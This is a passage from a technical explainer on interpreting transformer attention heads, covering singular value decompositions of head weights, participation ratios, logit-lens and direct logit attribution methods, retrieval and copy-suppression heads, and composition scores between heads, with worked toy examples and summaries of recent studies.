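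Even a large difference between these averages doesn't prove that the model uses it. Later components might not read v_1 at all, or one might read v_0 with more than twenty times the weight it gives v_1, so the difference of 0.2 would matter more than the difference of 4. The toy numbers make SV1 the better candidate, but only an intervention could show that it is task-relevant.

### Why the spectrum of W_O is weaker evidence still

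W_O is the last matrix a head applies, so it may seem natural to decompose it by itself and treat its largest singular values as the head's main outputs. But the division of labour between W_V and W_O is arbitrary. Take any invertible 64-by-64 matrix A, and replace W_V with W_V A and W_O with A⁻¹ W_O. Then

(W_V A)(A⁻¹ W_O) = W_V W_O = W_OV.

If the head has a value bias, we multiply it by A too. The new head attends to the same positions and writes the same vectors on every input, but its W_O can have very different singular values.

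We can build the two-direction toy head in several ways. In the simplest, the columns of W_V are the read directions u_0 and u_1, and the rows of W_O are 10v_0 and 2v_1. If A is diagonal with entries 20 and 0.5, the columns of W_V become 20u_0 and 0.5u_1, and the rows of W_O become 0.5v_0 and 4v_1. The largest singular value of W_O now belongs to v_1 instead of v_0.

| Version of the same head | Gain of v_0 in W_O | Gain of v_1 in W_O | Gains in W_OV |
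|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 10 | 2 | 10 and 2 |
| After A = diag(20, 0.5) | 0.5 | 4 | 10 and 2 |
| Balanced | 3.16 | 1.41 | 10 and 2 |

The balanced version splits each gain equally between the two matrices, so the singular values of W_O are the square roots of those of W_OV. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, pushes training towards this version because it has the smallest sum of squared weights of any version of the same head. If a trained head is close to balance, W_O and W_OV will give the same ordering of its directions. But an analyst would have to check each head for balance, and decomposing W_OV directly is less work.

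A does not change the subspace that the rows of W_O span, so a method that uses only this subspace avoids the problem. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds representative tokens for a head by projecting the unembedding onto the head's subspace, without ranking individual directions by gain. The result describes everything the head could write, but does not show which parts it uses.

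### Removing parts of the spectrum

Removing the large singular values from a trained model's weights does a lot of harm, which suggests that they are some guide to what the model uses. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) studied the weight spectra of BERT, Pythia-410M and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They removed parts of the spectra of BERT and Pythia-410M to see what the models lost.

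Random matrix theory predicts how the singular values of a large matrix of independent random numbers are distributed. The singular values of weight matrices roughly follow this distribution before training, so Staats and colleagues treat departures from it as signs of learning. They found many unusually large singular values in the query, key and value matrices. The singular values of the attention-output matrices, which join the W_O of all the heads in a layer, stayed much closer to the random distribution.

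The removal experiment in Pythia sorted the singular values of each matrix by size, divided them into ten equal groups, and set one group to zero in every matrix of one type, such as all the query matrices. It measured the resulting increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on a collection of books.

- Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity substantially for every type of matrix.
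- In the query, key and value matrices, smaller singular values also mattered, but less and less towards the bottom of the ranking.
- The attention-output matrices were the least sensitive overall, and only a few of their singular values had much effect.
- In the matrices that lead into and out of the MLP layers, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

Directions with high gain matter more on average. But the results for the MLP matrices show that gain does not reliably rank directions by importance, even when we average over thousands of them.

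Staats and colleagues offer an explanation based on the covariance of each matrix's inputs. They compared the matrix's input-side singular vectors with the eigenvectors of that covariance, recording each singular vector's largest inner product with any eigenvector. This overlap was high where the spectrum departed from the random prediction. In BERT's tenth block, for instance, it exceeded 0.5 for both the largest and the smallest singular values of one MLP matrix, whereas unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would typically give a maximum of only a little over 0.1. The query, key and value matrices showed high overlap for the largest singular values, while the attention-output matrix of Pythia's tenth block showed almost none.

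This is some evidence that gain and data are related in trained models, since the leading directions of the value matrices tend to line up with axes of the input. But the overlap ignores the eigenvalues. A singular vector scores equally well whether it matches a direction in which the inputs vary a lot or one in which they hardly vary, and the variance formula depends on how much they vary.

They also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. Accuracy stayed within the variation between random seeds when they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, but fell sharply when they removed the same tenth afterwards. Removing the largest tenth lowered accuracy significantly if done before fine-tuning and brought it close to guessing if done afterwards. Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works largely through directions with small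 singular values. They think this explains why some earlier studies found such directions essential while others found that models improved without them.

The comparison is imperfect because a model that loses some directions before fine-tuning can compensate for the loss during fine-tuning. But this cannot explain why the smallest tenth of singular values mattered more than most other groups after fine-tuning. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that this tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

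None of these experiments decomposed the W_OV of a single head. Pythia-410M has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, and a singular direction of a full value or attention-output matrix can mix contributions from all 16. The model's vectors have 1,024 entries, so zeroing one group in every attention-output matrix removes about 100 directions per layer, or nearly 2,500 across the model. The low sensitivity of these matrices also doesn't show that what heads write is unimportant, because each head's part of W_O depends on how training happened to divide the gain between W_O and W_V.

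One of their arguments does apply to single heads. In a square random matrix, many singular values are close to zero from the start, so a small one after training may just belong to a direction that the model never developed. In a matrix that is much longer than it is wide, all the singular values start well above zero, and a small one has usually shrunk during training. The W_V and W_O of one head in GPT-2 Small have this shape. If both were random, the largest of the 64 singular values of their product would be only about three times the smallest. A much smaller value in a trained head may therefore reflect something the head learned to ignore or to write weakly. The most direct evidence on individual heads is still Ahmad and colleagues' search for the directions that preserve GPT-2 Small's predictions.

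### Measuring the writes

The remedy is to record what the head writes. For the indirect-object task, this would go as follows:

1. Choose a few hundred prompts or more, with both answers equally common, and fix the position to study, here the final "to".
2. For each prompt, record the head's averaged value vector of 64 numbers and multiply it by W_O to get the write.
3. Stack the N writes as the rows of a matrix Y with N rows and 768 columns.
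4. Decompose Y as it stands. Then subtract from each column its mean and decompose it again.
5. For each singular direction of the weights, tabulate σ_k, the mean of y · v_k, its variance, and the difference between its averages for the two answers.

The right singular vectors of Y are the main axes of the writes, and its squared singular values, divided by N, are the mean squared amounts written along them. Once we subtract the mean, these amounts are variances. We need many more than 64 prompts, because the rank of Y cannot exceed N, and a small sample would make the head seem to use fewer directions than it does.

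Subtracting the mean can change which output direction comes out as dominant. In the two-direction toy head, the mean squared write is 26.02 along v_0 and 4 along v_1. The leading axis of Y is within one degree of v_0 before the mean is subtracted and within three degrees of v_1 afterwards. The uncentred decomposition shows where most of the head's output goes, including any constant part, while the centred one shows what changes between prompts. Both are valid, but a paper that reports a head's "dominant output direction" without saying which it used is hard to interpret.

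The choice of prompts matters just as much, because it determines C. If the prompts contain a hundred different names, most of the variance in a name mover's writes will probably come from differences between those names, and the difference between picking the indirect object and picking the subject may be spread over many axes. That second difference is easier to see in pairs of prompts that have the same two names and differ only in which one the second clause repeats. Subtracting one write from the other in each pair removes most of what the two prompts share.

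A few extreme inputs can also dominate a sum of squares. Some tokens in language models have residual-stream vectors far longer than the rest, and *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) traces these to the leading right singular vector of a matrix that approximates the module involved. This leading singular direction does have a large effect on real inputs, but only for a few tokens. The result concerns whole modules, not individual heads, but it is a good reason to plot the writes before trusting their leading axis, and to check whether the axis stays much the same without the largest few rows of Y.

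### How many directions does a head use?

We can reduce the spectrum of Y to a single number that estimates how many directions the writes occupy. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses the participation ratio. If s_i are the singular values of the recorded outputs, then

p_i = s_i² / Σ_j s_j² and PR = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i).

The p_i are shares that add up to 1, and PR is the exponential of their entropy. PR is 1 when all the output lies along one direction and n when it is spread evenly over n directions. For the toy head without mean subtraction, the shares are 0.867 and 0.133, the entropy is 0.392, and PR is about 1.48. After mean subtraction, the writes for A and B lie on a single line, so PR is exactly 1.

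Other authors use the name "participation ratio" for 1 / Σ p_i², which gives 1.30 here. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, and which gives 1.15 here. They found that the stable rank of the value activations in Llama 70B was about 0.5% of its maximum. If the mean is not subtracted, a value this low can arise just because all the vectors share a large constant part.

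Xu's main experiment used a model with 51 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories with a retrieval task mixed in. In this task, one of 512 codewords appears near the start of the text as a secret code, and the model has to give the code after reading other material. At checkpoints during training, Xu ran 2,000 such examples and recorded the output of each of the 128 heads at the position where the model has to answer.

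In one training run, the participation ratios of four heads in layer 0 rose from about 2 at step 400 to about 22 or more by step 1,000, as the model learned the task. Xu's explanation is that the heads at first attended to some default position whatever the code was, so their outputs barely differed between examples, and later attended to the codeword, so their outputs varied with it. The attention patterns in the trained model support this. These heads put 14–27% of their attention on the codeword's position, while no other head in the layer put more than about 6% there.

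Xu then set the outputs of these heads to zero and measured how often the model retrieved the right code.

| Heads removed | Accuracy at step 800 | Accuracy at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.843 |
| The four heads | 0.396 | 0.151 |
| Four other heads in layer 0 | 0.982 | 0.847 |
| All 16 heads in layer 0 | 0.135 | 0.129 |

Removing the four heads damaged retrieval nearly as much as removing the whole layer, while removing four other heads did not damage it. (A figure caption in the paper gives a fall from about 0.96 to 0.20 at step 4,000, which does not match the tables.) In this run, the participation ratio could be used to identify the heads that mattered for retrieval without using the correct answers.

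In a second training run, the measure pointed to two heads in layer 6 and two in layer 7, and removing them lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273. But removing instead the four layer-0 heads that had mattered in the first run lowered it to 0.251, although the measure had not pointed to any head in layer 0 this time. So the measure missed a group of heads that mattered at least as much as the ones it found.

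Another problem is that Xu records the averaged value vectors before they are multiplied by W_O, so the participation ratio depends on the arbitrary division between W_V and W_O. In the toy head, the ratio would be 1.66 for the simplest version and 1.02 after applying A = diag(20, 0.5), though both versions write identical vectors. This dependence is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise that coincides with learning the task, but it makes smaller differences between heads hard to interpret. Measuring the vectors that the head writes would avoid this problem. Xu also does not mention subtracting the mean, and the claim that a ratio near 1 indicates an output independent of content makes sense only if the mean is not subtracted.

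A high ratio doesn't always reflect useful computation. In the Pythia models, layer-0 heads have ratios of around 60 before training, because random attention mixes different words on every prompt. Their ratios fall to between 2 and 30 by the end of training. To avoid ranking these heads too highly, Xu ranks heads by the sum of PR − 1 over training, which favours heads that keep a high ratio.

In larger models, this ranking no longer identifies the heads that perform the task. Xu tested induction in three models that use about a billion parameters per token. In this task, the text contains token A followed by B, then later A again, and the model should predict B. The highest-ranked heads were mostly in layers 0 and 1 and responded to content in a general way, and the heads that performed induction ranked below them. The same problem appears in the smaller Pythia-410M, where eleven heads attended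 strongly to the token after the earlier A, but only three of them were among the top 30 by participation ratio. Removing the top six reduced accuracy from 3.7% to 2.1%, while removing all eleven reduced it to zero.

Xu acknowledges this and presents the participation ratio as a general indicator of specialisation. To find the heads for a particular task, Xu also screens heads by where they attend and then runs removal experiments.

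The evidence from the larger models is weak. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* is a preprint by a single author, and the billion-parameter models had a baseline accuracy of only 1% to 5% on induction. The random controls also sometimes gave erratic results. In Pythia 1B, removing one randomly chosen set of heads raised accuracy from about 4% to 36%, while accuracy averaged 8% across eight other random sets. Xu could not find a consistent cause.

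The participation ratio also discards the directions. A head with a ratio of 22 might be writing codewords, positions in the text, or anything else that differs between the prompts, and we can only tell which by looking at the vectors it writes.

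## Projecting a head's output onto the vocabulary

Multiplying a write direction by the unembedding only labels the direction with tokens. Doing the same to a recorded write shows which tokens the head promotes on a particular prompt and how much it adds to the right answer's score.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*. The method takes the residual stream after any layer and decodes it as though the remaining layers did not exist. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, write it in a form equivalent to

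LL(x) = softmax(LN(x) W_U),

where LN is the model's final layer normalisation. They applied it to GPT-2 on the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". Before one of the attention layers, the decoded probability of "Tokyo" was below 1%, and after it the probability was 25%. The two heads with the largest outputs in that layer decoded to "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". Katz and Belinkov think the two combine to produce "Tokyo".

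Decoding a single write is less straightforward than decoding the whole stream. The final normalisation divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so making a write a hundred times longer doesn't change the token probabilities. A head that adds almost nothing to the stream can therefore appear to make a confident prediction. Katz and Belinkov found that only the few heads with the largest outputs in a layer shared many of their top tokens with the layer's total attention output. A token list for a write should always include the write's length.

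The normalisation also adds a fixed vector β at the end, which the unembedding turns into a bonus or penalty for each token that is the same on every prompt. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses this bonus or penalty to measure how readily GPT-2 Small produces a token regardless of context. If we include β when we decode one head's write, tokens that the model produces readily will rank higher for reasons unrelated to the head.

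Katz and Belinkov also decoded an attention layer of GPT-2 Small on the prompt about Mary and John. In layer 10, one of the negative name movers ranked "Mary" last in the vocabulary, so looking only at the top of the list would have missed the main thing this head does. The token that a layer's output favours by itself can also differ from the one the model predicts after adding that output to the stream. The layer's attention output as a whole decoded to "John", with "Mary" second at about 2%, but after the model added it, the stream gave "Mary" a probability of almost 93%.

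We should decode a head's output only after multiplying it by W_O. Katz and Belinkov tested this on 100 factual prompts, such as "The capital of Norway is", that GPT-2 Medium answered correctly. They compared the top 50 tokens of each head's output with the top 50 of the layer's attention output, of the whole layer's output and of the final prediction. They found no relationship when they decoded the averaged values before W_O. After W_O, the overlap grew with depth, then declined somewhat in the last layers.

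Projecting a head's averaged values onto the vocabulary without first applying W_O gives meaningless results, because the split between W_V and W_O is arbitrary. The mistake is easy to make because the averaged values of all the heads in a layer, once concatenated, have the same length as the residual stream, so code that skips W_O still runs and returns a list of tokens.

### Direct logit attribution

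Direct logit attribution avoids the problem of length by dividing every write by the same number, the scale the model applied to the whole stream on that prompt. Suppose we want to know how much a head favoured token a (Mary) over token b (John) at the final position.

Let x be the final stream at that position, m the mean of its 768 entries and s their standard deviation. Let w_t be the unembedding vector of token t, with each entry already multiplied by the matching gain of the final normalisation. If **1** is the vector of 768 ones, the logit of t is

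logit(t) = (x − m**1**) · w_t / s + c_t,

where c_t is the fixed bonus or penalty that comes from β. Subtracting the logit of b from that of a gives

logit(a) − logit(b) = (x − m**1**) · (w_a − w_b) / s + c_a − c_b.

The stream x is a sum of vectors, and its mean m is the sum of their means. If we keep s at its recorded value, the first term splits into one part for each vector. For a write y whose entries have mean m_y, that part is

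attribution of y = (y − m_y**1**) · (w_a − w_b) / s.

If we have already centred W_O, m_y is zero and we can leave it out. The attributions of the embeddings, the 144 heads, the 12 MLPs and the bias terms, together with c_a − c_b, must add up to the model's actual logit difference. If they don't, the analyst has made an error, often by forgetting the gains or the biases.

This sum includes only writes at the final position. A duplicate-token head that writes at the second "John" gets no direct attribution for the prediction made at "to", because that write goes into a different position's residual stream. Later heads have to move the information to the final position.

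Holding s fixed makes the parts add up, but an attribution then does not predict what would happen without the write. If a component writes exactly one tenth of the final stream, in the same direction as the rest, its attribution is a tenth of the logit difference (apart from the constant). Yet deleting it would shrink both the stream and s by a tenth, leaving the logits unchanged.

### Attribution for each singular direction

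A write is a sum over singular directions, so we can split its attribution in the same way. Substituting y = Σ_k σ_k (ν · u_k) v_k gives

attribution of direction k = σ_k × (ν · u_k) × [v_k · (w_a − w_b)] / s.

The third factor measures how well the write direction separates the two tokens. We assume here that each v_k has mean zero.

The numbers below are invented. They describe a head with four directions on a prompt where the answer is Mary, with s = 10.

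| | σ_k | Coefficient | v_k · w_Mary | v_k · w_John | Attribution, Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SV0 | 10 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.45 | +0.2 |
| SV1 | 5 | 3 | 0.90 | −0.10 | +1.5 |
| SV2 | 4 | −2 | −0.20 | 0.30 | +0.4 |
| SV3 | 2 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.6 |

The head as a whole adds 1.5 to the logit difference. SV0 has the largest gain and accounts for most of the length of the write, but it contributes only 0.2 because it raises both names by nearly the same amount. SV2 points towards John, but its coefficient is negative, so its contribution favours Mary. SV3's contribution favours John, which can't be seen from the head's total alone.

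We can't tell from one prompt whether these contributions depend on the answer. To find out, we can swap the two names' roles, so that John is correct, and record the coefficients again.

| | New coefficient | New attribution, Mary minus John | Mean attribution to the right answer over both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV0 | 4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| SV1 | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| SV2 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| SV3 | 5 | −0.6 | 0 |

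SV3 favours John whichever name is correct, so its attribution on the first prompt reflected a fixed preference. Only the contributions of SV1 and SV2 change with the correct answer. Balanced pairs of prompts like these are easy to make for many tasks, and averaging over them removes constant preferences.

Each factor in the formula can hide information. If two gains are nearly equal, contributions can shift between the two directions while their sum stays about the same. The coefficient adds up what the head reads from every position, so it can be close to zero because the head reads nothing along u_k or because two positions cancel. The third factor measures a direction's effect on only two tokens, so it doesn't show whether the direction raises only "Mary" or all female names. It is also zero for a direction that only later heads use.

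The scale s is the same for every component on a given prompt, so it cannot change their order on that prompt. It affects averages over prompts, though, because the same write contributes half as much when s is twice as large.

### Choosing what to compare

The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a write that raises every logit by 5 raises the logit of "Mary" by 5 but leaves the prediction unchanged. This happens to some extent in practice because GPT-2's unembedding vectors share a large component. *Measuring Affinity* reports that the cosine similarity between a token's unembedding vector and the mean unembedding vector averages 0.518 in GPT-2 Small. A write along that mean direction raises most logits together.

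When a task has an obvious wrong answer, a logit difference solves this problem. Otherwise we can centre the unembedding by subtracting the average token vector from each token's vector, which lowers the mean cosine similarity to −0.005. The attribution to a single token then measures how much the write raises that token's score relative to the average token's. This centring averages over the 50,000 tokens of the vocabulary, so it is different from removing the mean of a write's 768 entries. For any single write, it subtracts the same amount from every token's score, so it changes neither logit differences nor the order of tokens in the list.

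*Measuring Affinity* also scales each centred vector to length 1. Rare tokens, including the "glitch tokens" that hardly occurred in training, tend to have long unembedding vectors and would otherwise crowd the lists. Without centring or scaling, the rank correlation between the length of a token's vector and the length of its projection onto what a head can write averaged 0.67 over the 144 heads. With both steps, it averaged −0.16. Scaling makes the lists more readable, but the resulting numbers are no longer parts of a logit. The method also ranks tokens by the length of a projection, which is never negative, so a head that raises the logits of names and one that lowers them get similar lists.

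We can attribute a head's whole write or only the part that comes from one source position. The write y is the sum over j of α_j n_j W_OV, so each position has its own attribution, and these add up to the attribution of the whole write. Splitting the attribution by position shows whether a name mover raises the logit of "Mary" because of what it reads at "Mary" or because of what it reads at other positions.

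### Finding retrieval heads by what they write

One method for finding retrieval heads, which fetch information from a long context, uses the split by source position. An earlier method, by Wu and colleagues (2025), credits a head when the token it attends to most is in the relevant passage and matches the token the model generates. This works for copying, but the answer to a question may not appear at the position where the head reads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the logit of "Yuki", the name of a person in the same passage. Presumably earlier layers have brought information about Yuki to that position.

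Gema and colleagues' score, LOCOS, takes the dot product of the correct token's unembedding vector with the part of a head's output that comes from each position. It sums these products over the relevant passage (the "needle") and subtracts the average contribution of a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the context. In an illustrative example, the needle's 12 tokens add 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores about 4.5. Without the correction for length, most of the head's contribution to the answer would seem to come from irrelevant text.

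To show how this differs from scoring attention, Gema and colleagues split each position's output, before the attention weight, into a part along the answer's unembedding vector u and a part perpendicular to it. If c_j is the amount along u, the contribution of position j is

α_j × c_j × |u|².

An attention score uses only α_j, so two heads with identical attention patterns get the same score even if one writes towards the answer and the other at right angles to it. LOCOS reduces to an attention score when c_j is the same at every position.

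The perpendicular part has no effect on the answer's logit, but it can still affect which token the model chooses. A head that lowers the logit of "John" and leaves the logit of "Mary" unchanged helps the model choose "Mary". This method gives that head a score of zero, but a logit difference would detect its effect.

LOCOS also omits the final normalisation. Omitting s does not matter within one step, but it gives steps with a large final stream more weight in the average. Gema and colleagues treat the gains in the same way, but the gains differ between entries of the stream, so omitting them could change the order of the heads.

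They tested the score on NoLiMa, a benchmark of questions that share few words with the passage that answers them, using six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. After choosing the heads, they replaced each head's query with its average query, so that its attention no longer depended on the question. They then measured how much of the reference answer the model still produced on 800 other examples, using a score called ROUGE-L. For Qwen3-8B, the results were as follows:

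| Heads disabled | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 5 by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by Wu and colleagues' score, from copying tasks | 0.292 |
| Top 50 by Wu and colleagues' score, from NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Disabling randomly chosen heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. When the top LOCOS heads were disabled, recall of facts learned in training and simple arithmetic stayed near normal, so these heads are not important for everything the model does.

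LOCOS differs from the best earlier score in two ways, since it measures what a head writes and also contrasts the needle with the rest of the context. To separate the two effects, Gema and colleagues applied the same contrast to attention weights alone. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads chosen by this simpler score lowered ROUGE-L to 0.148, so roughly half of LOCOS's advantage over the best earlier score came from the contrast. In Qwen3-32B, ROUGE-L fell to 0.077 with LOCOS and 0.346 with the attention version. LOCOS was also better in Gemma-3-12B, and the two were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The attention version did better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Measuring writes therefore helped in three of the six models and gave more consistent results.

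Disabling heads chosen for raising the answer's logit might be bound to lower it, so Gema and colleagues also disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the answer's logit mainly from irrelevant text. Performance hardly changed. I expect this control to be a weaker test than it looks, because a head can also score negatively by writing against the answer when it reads the needle, and removing such a head would help. Replacing a query also leaves W_V and W_O intact, so a head that spreads its attention widely may still write much the same vector.

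The high-scoring heads are mostly in late layers in the Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-27B. This could be an artefact, because direct attribution ignores the layers between a write and the unembedding, and a late write has fewer of them to pass through. To check, Gema and colleagues used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens by Belrose and colleagues that first applies a linear map (plus a constant) learned separately for each layer. The map is trained to make the decoded stream match the model's final prediction, which corrects for some of what later layers usually do. In Gemma-3-27B, the high scores stayed in layers 35 to 60, although two heads in layer 11 also appeared. The correction closed much of the gap with the attention score when many heads were disabled, but it made the first few choices worse. No linear map can account for a write that becomes useful only after an MLP has transformed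 it.

### Heads that rule out digits in Sudoku

A head can also help by lowering the scores of wrong answers. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles and found a clear case of this. The model solved 97.5% of unseen puzzles completely. Its vocabulary has 729 placement tokens, one for each digit in each of the 81 cells, so a head's attributions form a map of the board.

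Several heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one region, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow computed these heads' direct attributions at the token that marks the end of the clues, over 6,400 puzzles. When a digit already appeared in one of the columns that a three-column head attends to, the head lowered that digit's logit in every cell of that column and raised it slightly in the other two. When the digit was absent from a column, the head raised its logit throughout that column. Heads for rows and boxes behaved the same way.

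They then replaced each of three heads' outputs with its average over 1,280 puzzles and measured the logits of illegal placements. The control for each head was a region of the same kind that the head does not specialise in. The labels below are the paper's, which seem to count heads from 1.

| Head | Region | Change in illegal logits there | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
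| L5H8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Illegal placements became more likely in exactly the regions identified by the attributions. The controls moved slightly in the opposite direction, so a shift in all 729 logits does not explain these changes in single logits.

Sudoku suits this method unusually well. Every output token has a precise meaning and the unembedding vectors reflect the rules, whereas words in ordinary language are not organised so neatly. The vectors for the same digit in the same row have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, rising to 0.37 if the cells also share a box, while those for unrelated tokens are nearly perpendicular. A head can therefore lower a digit's logits along a whole row by writing in one direction.

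The choice of tokens to compare can hide a neuron's effect. The final MLP layer of the same model contains 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. When such a neuron fires, it raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by about 3.00, with a standard deviation of only 0.10 between digits. Its attribution would therefore be almost zero if measured by the logit difference between two digits in that cell. But when Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the relevant neurons' activity with its average, the probability of the correct placement fell by 0.59. The digit was already fixed, and the neurons determined which cell the model filled next. To see their effect, we have to compare the correct token with a placement in another cell.

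### Copy suppression and the sign of a write

L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 Small, the negative name movers of the indirect-object circuit, lower the logit of the token they attend to. Their token lists can look similar to those of ordinary name movers because both kinds of head write along directions with names at one end. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, but flipping it doesn't change the product of the direction's coefficient and its alignment with a token. Summed over all directions, this product is negative for the name these two heads attend to.

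The same two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, seemed at first to help GPT-2 recall facts. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave it prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can repeat "Indonesian" from the prompt or recall "English" from its training. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, describes the study as an investigation of how such mechanisms compete. The attributions of both heads favoured the fact over the false statement, and Ortu and colleagues called heads of this kind factual recall heads. They thought these heads worked by suppressing the false token.

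The same logit difference can have several explanations. A head that adds 2 to the "English" logit and a head that subtracts 2 from the "Indonesian" logit both shift the difference by 2 in favour of the fact. Looking at the two logits separately would separate these cases, but a head might lower "Indonesian" because the statement is false or just because the word has already appeared. McDougall and colleagues (2023) found that L10H7 works against repetition on many kinds of text, which suggests the second explanation.

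Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, re-examined whether the heads suppress falsehoods or copying. Both explanations make the same prediction when the prompt contains a false statement, so the researchers also considered prompts that state the correct fact. In "The official language of Australia is English. The official language of Australia is", the heads should suppress "English" if they suppress copying, but not if they suppress only falsehoods. The researchers found that strengthening the heads can also suppress correct facts, and concluded that the heads suppress copying in general.

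They reproduced most of the original results, including the effect of strengthening the heads. This intervention multiplies α_j, the attention weight that a head at the final position places on the stated answer, so the corresponding part of the write grows without changing direction. On prompts with false statements, this made GPT-2 give the true answer more often up to a point, but larger multipliers made it produce other words. The best multiplier was 10, while Ortu and colleagues had reported 5, but the two gave similar results. Strengthening randomly chosen heads did not make GPT-2 give the true answer more often.

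Campregher and colleagues therefore still found that these heads can move the model towards a fact, but they explained it differently. "English" gains on "Indonesian" because the heads push "Indonesian" down, and they would push "English" down if the prompt had contained it. They also replaced "Redefine" with nine other openings, including "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true". The main heads varied somewhat in strength, but each still favoured the same answer.

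## Heads whose output is meant for later layers

A head can change the model's answer without favouring any particular token, by writing something that a later head uses to decide where to attend, as the S-inhibition heads of the indirect-object circuit do. Wang and colleagues' test for copying heads decodes a head's output into tokens and checks whether the top one is the token the head attended to. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) reports that the name mover L9H9 passes this test 100% of the time and the S-inhibition heads 0%. An analyst who relied on the token lists would conclude that the S-inhibition heads do nothing of interest.

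The unembedding turns almost any write into a ranking of 50,000 tokens, so an unreadable list shows only that the write doesn't line up with a recognisable group of words. Suppose a name mover splits its attention evenly between "Mary" and "John". If an earlier head's write raises Mary's attention score by 1 and lowers John's by 1, Mary's share of the attention rises from 50% to 88%. The name mover then writes mostly "Mary", although the earlier write may have added nothing to either name's logit.

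### Passing a write through a later head

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a later head can use an earlier write:

- In query composition, the write is at the position the later head attends from, and it changes where that head looks.
- In key composition, the write is at an earlier position, and it changes how much attention that position receives.
- In value composition, the write is also at an earlier position, and it changes what the later head copies from there.

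To test for any of these, we take the recorded write, pass it through the later head's query, key or value weights, and calculate how much the head's attention or output would change without it. For queries and keys we need the formula for the attention score. With W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ, the score that position i gives to position j in GPT-2 Small is

score(i, j) = n_i W_QK n_jᵀ / 8,

where 8 is √64. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in n_i if we hold n_j fixed and the other way round. GPT-2's biases add further terms, but the only one that affects the attention pattern depends on n_j, because the softmax cancels anything that is the same for every j.

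W_QK has a singular value decomposition too. To avoid confusion with W_OV, we call its singular values τ_k and its directions a_k and b_k, so that W_QK = Σ_k τ_k a_kᵀ b_k and

score(i, j) = Σ_k τ_k (n_i · a_k)(n_j · b_k) / 8.

Each term is large only if the vector at position i contains a_k and the vector at position j contains b_k, which are both directions that the head reads.

Now suppose an earlier head wrote y at position i. If we centre y, fold the normalisation gains into W_QK and hold the standard deviation s_i of the stream fixed, y contributes y/s_i to the later head's input. Its part of the score is

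Σ_k τ_k (y · a_k)(n_j · b_k) / (8 s_i).

We can also split y into the earlier head's own singular directions. Direction m of that head, with singular value σ_m and coefficient c_m, contributes

σ_m c_m × Σ_k τ_k (v_m · a_k)(n_j · b_k) / (8 s_i).

The inner products v_m · a_k measure how well a direction that one head writes matches a direction that the other reads. They depend only on the weights, while the rest depends on the prompt. As with logits, only differences between scores matter, so for the indirect-object task we should compare the contribution to Mary's score with the contribution to John's.

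For value composition, the later head's output changes by α_j y W_OV′ / s_j, where W_OV′ is the later head's OV matrix and j is the position of the write. These formulas describe only the direct path between two heads. The layers in between may also respond to the write by adding something that strengthens or cancels it.

### Finding the connection in the weights

Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score that measures how much two heads could communicate, without running the model. For query composition it is

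CS = ‖W_OV W_QK‖ / (‖W_OV‖ ‖W_QK‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It worked on toy models. In GPT-2 Small, however, Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

They got much clearer results by replacing W_OV with one term of its decomposition, σ_k u_kᵀ v_k. The singular value then cancels, leaving

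CS_k = ‖v_k W_QK‖ / ‖W_QK‖.

The original score is noisy because its square is an average of the squares of the 64 separate scores, weighted by σ_k². If all the gains are equal and one direction scores five times as high as each of the others, the score for the whole head is only about 17% higher than if all the directions had the lower score. The method is also limited because CS_k measures whether the later head could read a direction, but not how much the earlier head writes along it.

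Merullo and colleagues applied the score to pairs of heads whose interaction Wang and colleagues had already established.

| Earlier head | Later head | Composition | Directions that stand out |
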